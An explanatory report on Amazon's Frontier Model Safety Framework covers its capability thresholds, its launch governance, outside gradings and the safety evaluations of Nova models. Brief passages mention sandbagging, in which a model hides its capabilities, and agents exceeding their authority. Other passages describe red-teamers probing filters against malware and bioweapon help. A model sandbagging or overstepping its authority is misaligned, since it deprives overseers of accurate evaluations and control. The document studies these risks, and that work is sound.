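# Amazon's frontier model safety framework and its use of automated reasoning for AI safety

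## Amazon as an AI developer, and two meanings of AI safety

Amazon is an American technology company best known for its online shop. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations, and AI is a growing part of that business. Amazon also develops its own AI models. In February 2025 it published the Frontier Model Safety Framework, which describes levels of dangerous capability at which Amazon says it will not release a model to the public without adequate safeguards. Separately, AWS sells tools that check the outputs and actions of AI systems using automated reasoning, meaning software that proves or refutes statements in formal logic.

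Amazon's frontier model safety framework and its use of automated reasoning both count as work on AI safety, but in different senses of the phrase. The framework applies to only one of Amazon's three roles in AI.

### Builder, reseller and investor

Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and then generate text, including computer code. Amazon's early model family was Titan. Nova followed in December 2024, and a year later Amazon presented a second generation, which included Nova 2 Lite, a low-cost model for everyday office work, and Nova 2 Sonic, which holds spoken conversations. In July 2026 Amazon stopped active development of most of the Nova family, according to Business Insider reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*. Amazon's newest model, Ergo, came out on 1 December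 2026.

Ergo has open weights, which means anyone may download the numbers it acquired in training and run or modify the model. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that developers may build Ergo into commercial products under a free licence, subject to Amazon's acceptable use policy. With a closed model, customers send their requests to a service run by the developer or a reseller, who can filter those requests or cut a customer off.

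Amazon's second role is as a reseller. Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that lets businesses choose a model from Amazon or another developer and pay to run it. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, uses Anthropic's Claude on Bedrock to answer calls from its drivers, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026). Anthropic is one of the two AI developers that matter most to Amazon. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Bedrock now also sells OpenAI's models and several from Chinese companies.

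This business is growing fast. AWS took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39.3 per cent more than a year earlier, and Amazon told Observer that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as in the same quarter of 2025. It is harder to tell how much of this business involves Amazon's own models. Amazon claims tens of thousands of customers for Nova. Jeremy Roberts, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said he had seen little of Nova in his own work and thought AWS strongest as "a broker of AI services". Both statements can be true, because the number of customers does not measure how much they use Nova.

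Amazon is also a large investor in the developers whose models it resells. It had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by 30 June 2026, according to Amazon's quarterly filing as cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon bought $8 billion in notes convertible into shares between 2023 and 2025, and $10 billion in preferred stock in the spring of 2026. After Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.7 per cent of the company, worth about $159 billion at the offer price, according to figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

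In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would also invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met. TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, citing the company's filing, reports that Amazon had paid the full amount by the end of July. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek article that draws on the Financial Times, puts the resulting stake at about 5 per cent and notes that Amazon paid in full although OpenAI had met neither condition, a stock-market listing or a breakthrough product.

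Much of this money will come back to Amazon as payment for cloud computing. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, and OpenAI agreed in February to buy another $100 billion of AWS computing over eight years. Both have also committed to using Trainium, the AI chip Amazon designs. Amazon lists up to five gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic and about two for OpenAI.

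Amazon's stake, despite its size, gives it no say in how Anthropic tests and releases its models, because its Class N stock carries no votes. A company belonging to the founders has 50.1 per cent of the voting power on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect a majority of the board. Any influence Amazon has must come from its position as a supplier and reseller, which is fairly strong. Sales through the marketplaces of cloud providers, including Amazon, made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The same providers also compete with Anthropic. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the two companies as renting Anthropic its chips, reselling its models and selling rival AI.

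### What the framework leaves out

The framework covers only models that Amazon itself develops. When a bank runs Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic's policy governs dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's policy does so for a GPT model. Anews also lists DeepSeek V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 among Bedrock's offerings, and each is subject to whatever policy its Chinese developer has adopted. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2026 that the United States restrict new uses of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive settings, such as critical infrastructure, unless independently evaluated safeguards are in place. Amazon's framework does not provide such an evaluation for models that Amazon only resells.

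Two Anthropic products illustrate the division of labour. AWS added Claude Fable 5.2 to Bedrock on 9 November 2026. An Observer article on Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, explains that a sister product, Mythos 5.2, has the same underlying model but different capabilities and access terms, and that customers reach it through Anthropic's own verification programs. Anthropic, as the developer, makes the important safety decision here about who may use which capabilities.

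There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because a developer has the training data and the unreleased versions of a model and can change the model when a test goes badly, whereas a reseller mostly can't. But the framework may miss the models where it would matter most. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and dangerous abilities would probably appear first in such models. Amazon (2026) calls Ergo a frontier model among those with open weights. In Amazon's own test of software engineering, though, Ergo scored 65.4 out of 100 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 78.7. This gap suggests that the most capable models on Bedrock are other companies' models, which fall outside the framework. It proves little about any particular danger, because a coding test is a poor guide to what a model knows about pathogens, for example.

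Customers can also change a model after its release. Nova Forge, a service that Amazon launched alongside Nova 2, gives companies access to partly trained versions of Nova so that they can mix in their own data and make their own variants. Ergo is even more open to change, since anyone can alter it on hardware that Amazon never sees. Tests before release can try to anticipate such changes, but Amazon has no way to repeat the tests on every altered copy.

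### Two aims under one name

The first meaning of AI safety is preventing AI from contributing to a catastrophe, either because a person misuses it or because the people in charge lose control of it. For example, someone with some training in biology might ask a language model for help making a biological weapon, and if the model answers well, many people who never used it could die. Such catastrophes are rare, perhaps unprecedented, and in cases of misuse somebody is actively trying to get around the protections.

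Suppose an airline puts a chatbot on its website. The airline's written policy allows refunds on its cheapest tickets only within a day of purchase, but the chatbot promises one to a customer who bought such a ticket three days ago. This is a hallucination, a fluent and plausible statement that is false or that the model's source material does not support. The airline must either pay or break a promise made in its name, and if the chatbot handles thousands of conversations a day, the mistake will recur. The second meaning of AI safety is preventing such mistakes by making a deployed system give correct answers and follow its operator's rules.

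A system can meet one of these aims and fail the other. A wrong answer about a refund is harmful, but so is a correct answer that helps a terrorist make a weapon, and a tool that compares answers with a refund policy would not flag it. A model too weak to help any terrorist could still misquote the policy. So evidence that a product makes a chatbot more accurate is not, on its own, evidence about catastrophe, and a clean result on a weapons test gives an airline no reason to trust what its chatbot promises. WGCU explains "alignment", a word Anthropic has used since its founding, as the idea that AI should be harmless and act in line with human values and intent, which could describe either aim.

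The two aims are closest for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. For example, an agent might issue a refund that a chatbot could only promise. An agent that exceeds its authority has broken a rule, which is the second kind of failure. If it is capable enough and has access to something important, it could also cause the first kind. Limiting which actions an agent can carry out could help prevent both.

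Companies that use agents worry mostly about everyday losses. Schmidt told Observer that AWS customers keep asking who decides what an agent may do and how they can see what it has done. When AWS announced Greenlight, a service that blocks an agent's actions if they violate a company's rules, it gave "moving money, booking airline flights, or handling customer data" as examples of high-stakes tasks (quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, 2026). Mistakes in these tasks can matter a good deal to the company concerned, but they are far less serious than the use of biological weapons.

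Greenlight is a type of guardrail, a check around a model that blocks, changes or labels its inputs or outputs. Guardrails can serve either aim. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents is a guardrail, and so is a program that compares a chatbot's answer with the refund policy. Neither changes what the model has learned or can do.

The two aims have drawn on different people and money. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways of doing the most good, was an early source of funding and staff for work on catastrophic AI risk. Demand for the second kind of safety comes largely from businesses that want to put a model in front of their customers, or give it access to their accounts, without it making mistakes they would have to apologise for. Amazon sells this second kind of safety as a product, often alongside the computing and the underlying model.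 Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that customers who get most of their infrastructure and controls from one provider should think about independent assurance, because they still need ways of testing whether the controls work.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon's early public promises on AI mixed the two aims. In July 2023, it and other leading AI companies made voluntary commitments that they had worked out with the Biden administration. Amazon published a list of eight, several of which concern severe harm. The companies promised to test their models internally and externally by attacking them (red-teaming), and to include "bio, cyber, and other safety areas" in the tests. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around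 safeguards.

Other items covered more ordinary problems. Users should be able to tell when audio or images are AI-generated, and companies should prioritize research on bias and privacy, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish their systems' limitations. The last item was a promise to use frontier AI on society's greatest challenges, which has little to do with safety in either sense.

The White House and the companies intended the commitments only for future models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not cover Titan, which Amazon was already offering. The commitments also set no capability level at which a company would have to stop, and no penalty for a company that broke them.

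Later in the statement, Amazon described its existing work, focusing almost entirely on the quality and security of its products. It cited a coding assistant that scans for security flaws, a tool that measures bias, and Titan's filters against hate speech, profanity and violence. None of these examples tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon. That is understandable for 2023, when Amazon's models were not among the strongest, but the examples show that, of the two aims, product quality and security was the one the company already had products for.

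### Dates

- **July 2023.** Amazon joins the White House commitments.
- **May 2024.** At an international summit on AI in Seoul, Amazon and other developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promises to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks, which the 2023 list had lacked.
- **December 2024.** Amazon launches Nova. AWS opens a preview of Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a Bedrock feature that translates a model's answer into logic and tests it against a formal version of a written policy.
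- **February 2025.** Amazon publishes the Frontier Model Safety Framework.
- **August 2025.** AWS makes ARc generally available.
- **July 2026.** Business Insider reports that Amazon is winding down most of the Nova models. According to Mint's *Amazon layoffs*, Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic are among the products that stay in active use.
- **December 2026.** Amazon releases Ergo, and AWS opens a public preview of Greenlight.

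## What Amazon's capability thresholds commit it to

Amazon promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model. The Frontier Model Safety Framework supports that promise by setting out which abilities count as dangerous, how Amazon will test for them and who inside the company must approve a launch.

Amazon wrote the framework to keep a promise it made in Seoul in May 2024. The companies that signed the commitments there agreed to set thresholds, to explain how they would keep their models below them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Twelve had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and gave Amazon feedback on its draft. METR's *Frontier AI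 Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published none.

### A line drawn at what a model can do

A critical capability threshold describes an ability. If Amazon's tests show that a model has that ability, Amazon must add safeguards before releasing it. Developers and regulators also set other kinds of thresholds, which are easy to confuse with this one.

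A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For example, SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute is easy to count, and a developer knows the figure before anyone has tried the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Two models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in how much virology they have learned.

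An outcome threshold is defined by the catastrophe a model could help cause. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, Meta lists scenarios that could end in catastrophe, then asks whether a model would substantially contribute to carrying one out.

Amazon's thresholds contain no probabilities or death tolls, and the company describes the harm it wants to avoid only as "severe public safety risks". It could instead set a limit based on a risk estimate, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 20,000 people, and releasing a model would raise the chance to 3 in 10,000. Expected deaths would rise from two a year to six, and a company could declare in advance that four more a year is too many.

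A model's risk depends on who can use it as well as on what it can do. A model with a dangerous ability may pose little risk if only a dozen vetted people can use it. Giving a hundred million people access to a model may add a good deal of risk even if the model falls short of the threshold.

### The three thresholds

A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert in the subject "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. The instruction must also provide "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, such as internet search. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with whatever else they could use.

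Each qualifier narrows the threshold. A model that helped a trained virologist design a more dangerous pathogen would not reach it, because a virologist is an expert. A model would also fall short if it helped a beginner produce a weapon but not deploy it, or if its help worked only occasionally.

For offensive cyber operations, Amazon assumes a more skilled user, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. A model reaches the threshold if it gives this person enough uplift to "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" and to automate exploiting them. A model that only made well-known attacks easier to carry out would stay below the threshold, even if criminals found it very useful.

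To reach the threshold for automated AI research and development (AI R&D), a model must be able to replace human researchers, "fully automating the research, development, and deployment of frontier models". The resulting models must also pose severe risk, for example by speeding up work on CBRN weapons.

How strict Amazon's thresholds are depends on what counts as a publicly available tool. If the term includes other companies' open-weight models, each dangerous model they release raises the level that an Amazon model has to reach. OpenAI avoided this problem in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by SaferAI, warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.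 In Amazon's defence, a model that adds nothing to what an attacker can already download probably does little extra harm, though every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others' models.

### From the first test to the launch

Amazon says it evaluates frontier models during training and before deployment, and will retest deployed models before any major update that could meaningfully improve their capabilities. If a new model reaches a threshold, the procedure is roughly as follows.

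1. Amazon runs a maximal capability evaluation, a test meant to find the most the model can do in a dangerous domain. The methods include automated benchmarks, attacks by expert red-teamers, and uplift studies, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model and another group without it.
2. The evaluation team reports the result to the senior vice president responsible for the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel.
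3. Senior leadership reviews the plan for safeguards and for measuring how well they work. Safety measures, such as refusal training and filters on prompts and answers, are meant to stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability. Security measures are meant to stop outsiders from stealing the weights or disabling the filters.
4. Amazon runs a safeguards evaluation to find out whether these protections are adequate, for example whether a malicious user can still reliably get the dangerous help.
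5. Senior leadership reads the results and makes a go/no-go decision. If the safeguards are inadequate, Amazon must find better ones before it deploys the model.
6. When it launches the model, Amazon publishes information about the evaluation in the model's documentation.

Amazon also promises to revisit the framework itself at least once a year.

Amazon's framework sets no pass mark for safeguards. Suppose a new model can coach a beginner through making a nerve agent, and Amazon adds a filter to block such conversations. If hired red-teamers get past the filter in one attempt out of fifty, the people making the decision have to judge whether that is good enough. The framework also doesn't specify which benchmark scores or uplift results would put a model over a threshold.

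Amazon explains this flexibility by saying that a single evaluation usually won't be enough to show whether a model has reached a threshold. That seems right, since a model can do well on a test because it has memorised the answers, or badly because the testers used it poorly. But the flexibility also means that nobody outside Amazon can predict the decision or check it afterwards.

Amazon is also inconsistent about when a safeguards evaluation is necessary. It mostly ties safeguards to crossing a threshold, but in the governance section it writes that all its frontier models will undergo both evaluations before deployment, and that models "may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied". On this stricter reading, even a model below every threshold needs tested safeguards.

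### From "below the threshold" to "safe to release"

Amazon's published evaluations treat a result below the thresholds as grounds for release. Krishna (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, concluded that this model was "safe for public release as per our commitments". If that means only that Amazon has kept its promise, it follows directly from the test results. If it means that releasing the model is safe, the argument needs at least four more premises:

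- The three domains include all the severe risks that the release could bring.
- A model below a threshold adds little risk in that domain.
- The tests would have found the dangerous ability if the model had it.
- The versions people go on to use are no more dangerous than the version Amazon tested.

Amazon has no threshold for harmful manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or stop a model). Stelling and colleagues mark Amazon down because it leaves out persuasion and loss of control without explaining why.

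Cohere, a smaller developer that left out autonomy and self-replication, did explain why. It said that research on these dangers lacks mature methods and clear accounts of how the harm would happen. Amazon could say the same, and add that a model too weak to do AI research without help is probably too weak to escape determined human control. This would be a fairly good reply for a chatbot, but a weaker one for an agent with access to important systems. Such an agent could do serious damage in pursuit of the wrong goal even if it couldn't do AI research on its own, and Amazon promotes Ergo for agent work.

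The AI R&D threshold partly covers this, but Amazon set it extremely high. A model could do nine-tenths of the work of developing frontier models almost instantly, while people did the rest at their usual speed. Research would go about ten times faster, but the model would still be below the threshold because it had not fully automated the work. Amazon's stated concern is that automated R&D could bring forward models with enhanced CBRN or cyber capabilities, and by that reasoning the danger starts long before full automation.

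Amazon's best reply is probably that any such model it built would itself have to pass the CBRN and cyber tests, so the R&D threshold is only a backstop. Amazon also points out that the same automation could help with global challenges, which is a reason not to restrict it too early. But faster research leaves less time to design tests and safeguards. At ten times the speed, a yearly review of the framework would have to cover what used to be ten years of progress.

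A model below a threshold can still add considerable risk. Suppose a hundred people without expertise try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and a model raises that chance to 5 per cent. The expected number of successes rises from one to five, but a 5 per cent success rate is not reliable, so the model would not meet Amazon's definition. The problem is a general one because the threshold describes what a single user could do, while the risk also depends on how many people try.

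A lower threshold with milder consequences would help here. Amazon has only one threshold in each domain, which Stelling and colleagues consider less mature than the graded thresholds some other companies use. Amazon could reply that it can test an ability before release but can mostly only guess at the probability of an unprecedented attack. Its competitors haven't solved this problem either, and all twelve companies in the assessment scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. This difficulty is a good excuse for not setting a numerical risk limit, but it doesn't explain why Amazon has no intermediate threshold.

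METR counts Amazon among the seven companies, out of twelve, whose policies include drawing out a model's full capabilities, which is the right aim for tests meant to find dangerous abilities. Still, failing to get a dangerous answer is weaker evidence than getting one, because an attacker may have more time, better tools or a cleverer method than the testers. Stelling and colleagues also mention sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

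Outside testers reduce the chance that everyone evaluating a model misses the same problem. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) names two that worked on Nova Premier: Nemesys Insights for CBRN and METR for AI R&D. The framework describes such collaborations but does not require Amazon to have outsiders repeat its tests on each new model.

The last premise is the hardest to defend for an open-weight model such as Ergo, because Amazon can't filter or recall the copies that people download and alter. Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model* reports that users who host the model are responsible for securing their own deployments.

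The framework has no provision for open weights. Its security measures are meant to keep unauthorised people away from the weights, so they serve no purpose once Amazon has published them. The promise to train models to resist malicious fine-tuning is the one safeguard that still applies. Amazon could argue that a model below every threshold needs no special protection wherever it runs. The case for releasing Ergo would then depend almost entirely on the maximal capability evaluation, which would have to cover what a determined attacker could turn the model into.

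### Internal use and the power to decide

The framework restricts deployment but not development, although the Seoul commitments mention both. It lets Amazon keep training a model that has crossed a threshold and use it inside the company. In METR's comparison, Amazon is among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment but not among the eight with conditions for halting development.

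This gap matters most for AI R&D, because the company that builds a model capable of replacing AI researchers is the obvious one to use it. If Amazon withheld such a model from the public but used it to develop the next one, it would keep its promise while causing the acceleration it warns of.

Amazon's description of its security practices suggests a partial answer. Employees undergo background checks, only members of approved groups can access model data, and a security team follows up on unusual access. These employees are much less likely than an anonymous customer to build a nerve agent. But the controls guard against theft and misuse, and in AI R&D the danger may come from using the model as intended.

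Amazon also doesn't explain what "publicly" covers. The word might or might not include a preview for selected customers, or the partly trained versions of Nova that companies can get through Nova Forge. In other passages, Amazon writes that it "will not deploy" a model without safeguards, which a strict reader could take to cover releases that aren't public.

The people who decide whether to launch a model also have reasons to want a launch. One of the three recipients of a threshold report is the senior vice president whose team developed the model. The other two, the chief security officer and legal counsel, have other priorities, which offers some protection, and a result that all three have seen should be hard to suppress. But the framework does not specify which senior leaders make the final decision or what happens if they disagree with the evaluators. It gives nobody a veto and has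 no role for Amazon's board or any outside body. A model that comes close to a threshold without reaching it does not trigger a special report, although Amazon reviews evaluation results during every launch.

Amazon's approach has some merit, because executives who run a product have the authority to stop it, and a named person is easier to hold responsible than a committee. Stelling and colleagues rate Amazon highly, relative to other companies, for having a defined go/no-go procedure and a clear route for reporting risks to senior management. They found that only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated risk officer. Amazon's lack of independent oversight is therefore normal for the industry, though it would be unusual in banking or aviation.

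### Other frameworks and outside gradings

Amazon's framework is simpler than those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and relies more on trust in the company. The other three no longer use a single threshold per domain. According to Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, an OpenAI model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has two sets of levels, "tracked" and "critical", which cover misuse, machine-learning R&D and misalignment. It connects them to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's framework relies on published risk reports, safety roadmaps and external review.

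A framework can become fuller without becoming stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but concluded that company frameworks still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. The main complaints about Amazon's framework are the same, though Amazon is not among the nine companies the index grades.

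The most detailed grade for Amazon comes from Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 for no mention to 100 per cent for exemplary treatment, and commitments worded "we may" scored lower than those worded "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

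| | Amazon | Median of 12 | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 11% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 23% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 22% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 51% |

Amazon tied for sixth with Microsoft. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. Amazon's best marks relative to the other companies were for containment, the measures that protect a model from theft. It was the only company to mention using formal methods, or mathematical proof, to check security-critical software. Its worst results were for deciding which risks to look for.

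The totals, including Amazon's 18 per cent, measure what the frameworks contain against a deliberately aspirational benchmark, not what the companies do in practice. A company with good unpublished practices would score badly, and one that broke its promises could score well. The assessors also did not judge quality, so a company could get credit for a threshold that it had set far too high. They disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

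METR's comparison records which of nine common elements each framework contains, without scoring them. Amazon's has eight, lacking only conditions for halting development. This is compatible with SaferAI's 18 per cent grade, because SaferAI assesses how detailed and firm the elements are.

### Revisions since February 2025

Amazon's first yearly review of the framework was due by February 2026, but no revised version has turned up. In October 2025, the links in Amazon's report to the G7 process still led to the February 2025 version. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who evaluated Nova 2 Lite that January, cited the framework from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and used the same three domains. A newer version could still exist, but Amazon could also have kept its promise without publishing one, because it committed to revisit the text every year and update it only "as necessary".

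The framework now appears to need some changes. It still presents the Amazon AGI SF Lab, which Amazon closed in 2026, as one of the company's investments in safety research. Amazon also promised to update the framework after significant technological developments, and its first release of an open-weight frontier model seems to qualify as one.

New versions of a safety framework aren't always improvements. Stelling and colleagues found, for example, that Google DeepMind had replaced a fixed schedule for evaluations with "regular" ones. Still, outsiders can compare versions when a company publishes its revisions.

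### What the law now requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The framework must also address internal deployment, which Amazon's thresholds do not cover. The law allows several levels of threshold but does not require them, so Amazon's single level per domain is not a problem in itself.

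The law makes a covered company's voluntary promises legally binding. Breaking its own framework can cost the company up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. AWS took in that much in sales about every three minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, since vague commitments are harder to violate.

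Whether SB 53 covers Amazon depends on the law's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because Amazon's annual revenue is well above the other threshold, $500 million. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or 330 billion operations per token for Ergo. Reaching 10²⁶ would then take about 300 trillion tokens, several times more than developers have usually reported using, so Ergo may well be below the threshold. This estimate is rough, partly because the law also counts compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even if Ergo is below the threshold, one larger Amazon model would be enough to bring the company under the law.

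The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. As adopted, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which Ergo would reach at about 30 trillion training tokens. Developers of such models can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, and Amazon was on the European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

The code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that defines measurable risk tiers in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Amazon's thresholds describe capabilities, but it is hard to see how "material uplift" is measurable without a number. A template that METR (2025) based mainly on the code has four risk categories, including loss of control and harmful manipulation, for which Amazon has no thresholds. The template also includes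 independent external assessments and deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

The February 2025 text would therefore probably not satisfy the code by itself. Amazon may have given the AI Office a fuller, unpublished document. Other companies already have more than one framework. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulation alongside its voluntary policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework as well as its Preparedness Framework. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) discusses both examples.

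## Testing models against the thresholds, from Nova Premier to Ergo

Amazon has published two evaluations that show how it applies its thresholds. Krishna reported on Nova Premier in July 2025, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covers Nova 2 Lite. Amazon concluded in both reports that the model was below every threshold and safe to release. No such evaluation of Ergo has been found, although a mistake would be hardest to correct with that model.

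Nova Premier was Amazon's most capable model when it came out. It could process text, images and video, and customers could use it to train customised versions of smaller Nova models, according to Amazon. Amazon compared it with Nova Pro, an earlier and weaker model. Nemesys Insights assessed CBRN risks and METR reviewed the AI R&D results, but Amazon relied on its own security teams to assess cyber attack risks.

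### Weapons knowledge in Nova Premier

Amazon's automated tests measured what each model knew about hazardous biology and chemistry, and whether it could correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. The table shows each model's score out of 1. The figures for Nova 2 Lite and for the virology test come from Krishna and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
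| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions on how to fix an error in a lab procedure | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 open-ended samples on mistakes in 11 lab protocols | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting difficult virology protocols | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

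Random guessing on WMDP would score about 0.25, because each question has four options. Nova Pro already scored 0.82 on the biology questions, so Nova Premier had little room to improve. Nova Premier gained more on laboratory procedures, where it answered about 15 more of the 108 ProtocolQA questions than Nova Pro and more than doubled Nova Pro's score on BioLP-Bench. These gains probably matter more, since a beginner following published instructions is likely to get stuck when an experiment fails for no obvious reason.

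Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite both scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than expert virologists, who averaged 22.1 per cent even with internet access. Krishna and colleagues give the experts' score to show how hard the test is, but don't comment on the models beating it. Although a good score on a written test doesn't mean a model could guide a beginner through months of lab work, the result is relevant to Amazon's threshold, which requires "expert-level" instruction.

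To test Nova Premier's answers, Nemesys then chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety. The model refused 17 per cent of the prompts and partly deflected another 18 per cent. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely not answer.

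Krishna calls this a 61 per cent false-negative rate but does not give the base. The 44 answers are 56 per cent of the 78, so the base is more likely to be the number of prompts marked for refusal, which would be about 72. If so, the model answered most of the questions it should have refused.

The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to breach the threshold for biological threats. Accuracy is necessary because a model that gets the science wrong can't teach anyone to make a weapon. It isn't sufficient because the model must also reliably help a non-expert through the whole process, including steps that correct answers may omit, and add something to what the person could have found elsewhere.

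Nemesys found one of the ingredients of a dangerous model and didn't test for the others, so its result is consistent with a model well below the threshold or one close to it. Nemesys described the analysis as limited and exploratory. The prompts were all about biology, so the study provides no evidence on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The study also did not measure uplift, because it had no control group. Suppose 30 out of 100 beginners can plan a difficult lab procedure correctly with Nova Premier's help. If 28 out of 100 can do it with a search engine, the model adds almost nothing, but if only 5 can, it adds a lot. Nemesys had experts grade answers but had no beginners attempt any tasks, so the difference can't be calculated.

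### Hacking skills

Nova Premier did better than Nova Pro on computer security knowledge but no better on practical hacking. Amazon tested practical skill with forty public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberate weakness in a program or cipher to recover hidden text. In the later comparison by Krishna and colleagues, each model solved one of the forty challenges (2.5 per cent) without guidance and three (7.5 per cent) with it.

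A model that solves so few public exercises is unlikely to discover valuable new vulnerabilities. Why it failed is less clear. In one challenge, content filters stopped Nova Premier before it had finished a working attack. In several others, it described a sound strategy but didn't carry out the last steps, which Krishna attributes to "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge".

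Krishna treats this as good news, but if the explanation is right, the low solve rate partly measures the model's caution. An attacker who bypassed that caution would get more help from the model than Amazon's testers did. The model may instead have been unable to finish the challenges, which would be more reassuring. Amazon could have told these explanations apart by running the same challenges on a version without refusal training or filters.

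Amazon's security teams also tried to get the model to help write malware that would evade detection, and to find serious, since-patched flaws in old versions of open-source software. They reported that the model deflected the requests, or that filters activated, once conversations reached advanced evasion techniques. This is useful evidence about the safeguards, but Krishna gives no success rates for either exercise and says little about what the model could have done with the safeguards off.

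### AI research and simulated agents

The evidence is strongest for AI R&D, where Nova Premier was far from the threshold. Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that an agent works on alone with limited computing power. In one task, the agent must repair a language model whose embedding layer, the part that turns words into numbers, has been corrupted. Nova Premier worked out the damaged model's dimensions from error messages but submitted a repair that crashed. In another task, it rebuilt a model using only a short list of permitted operations, but the result was no better than the starting model.

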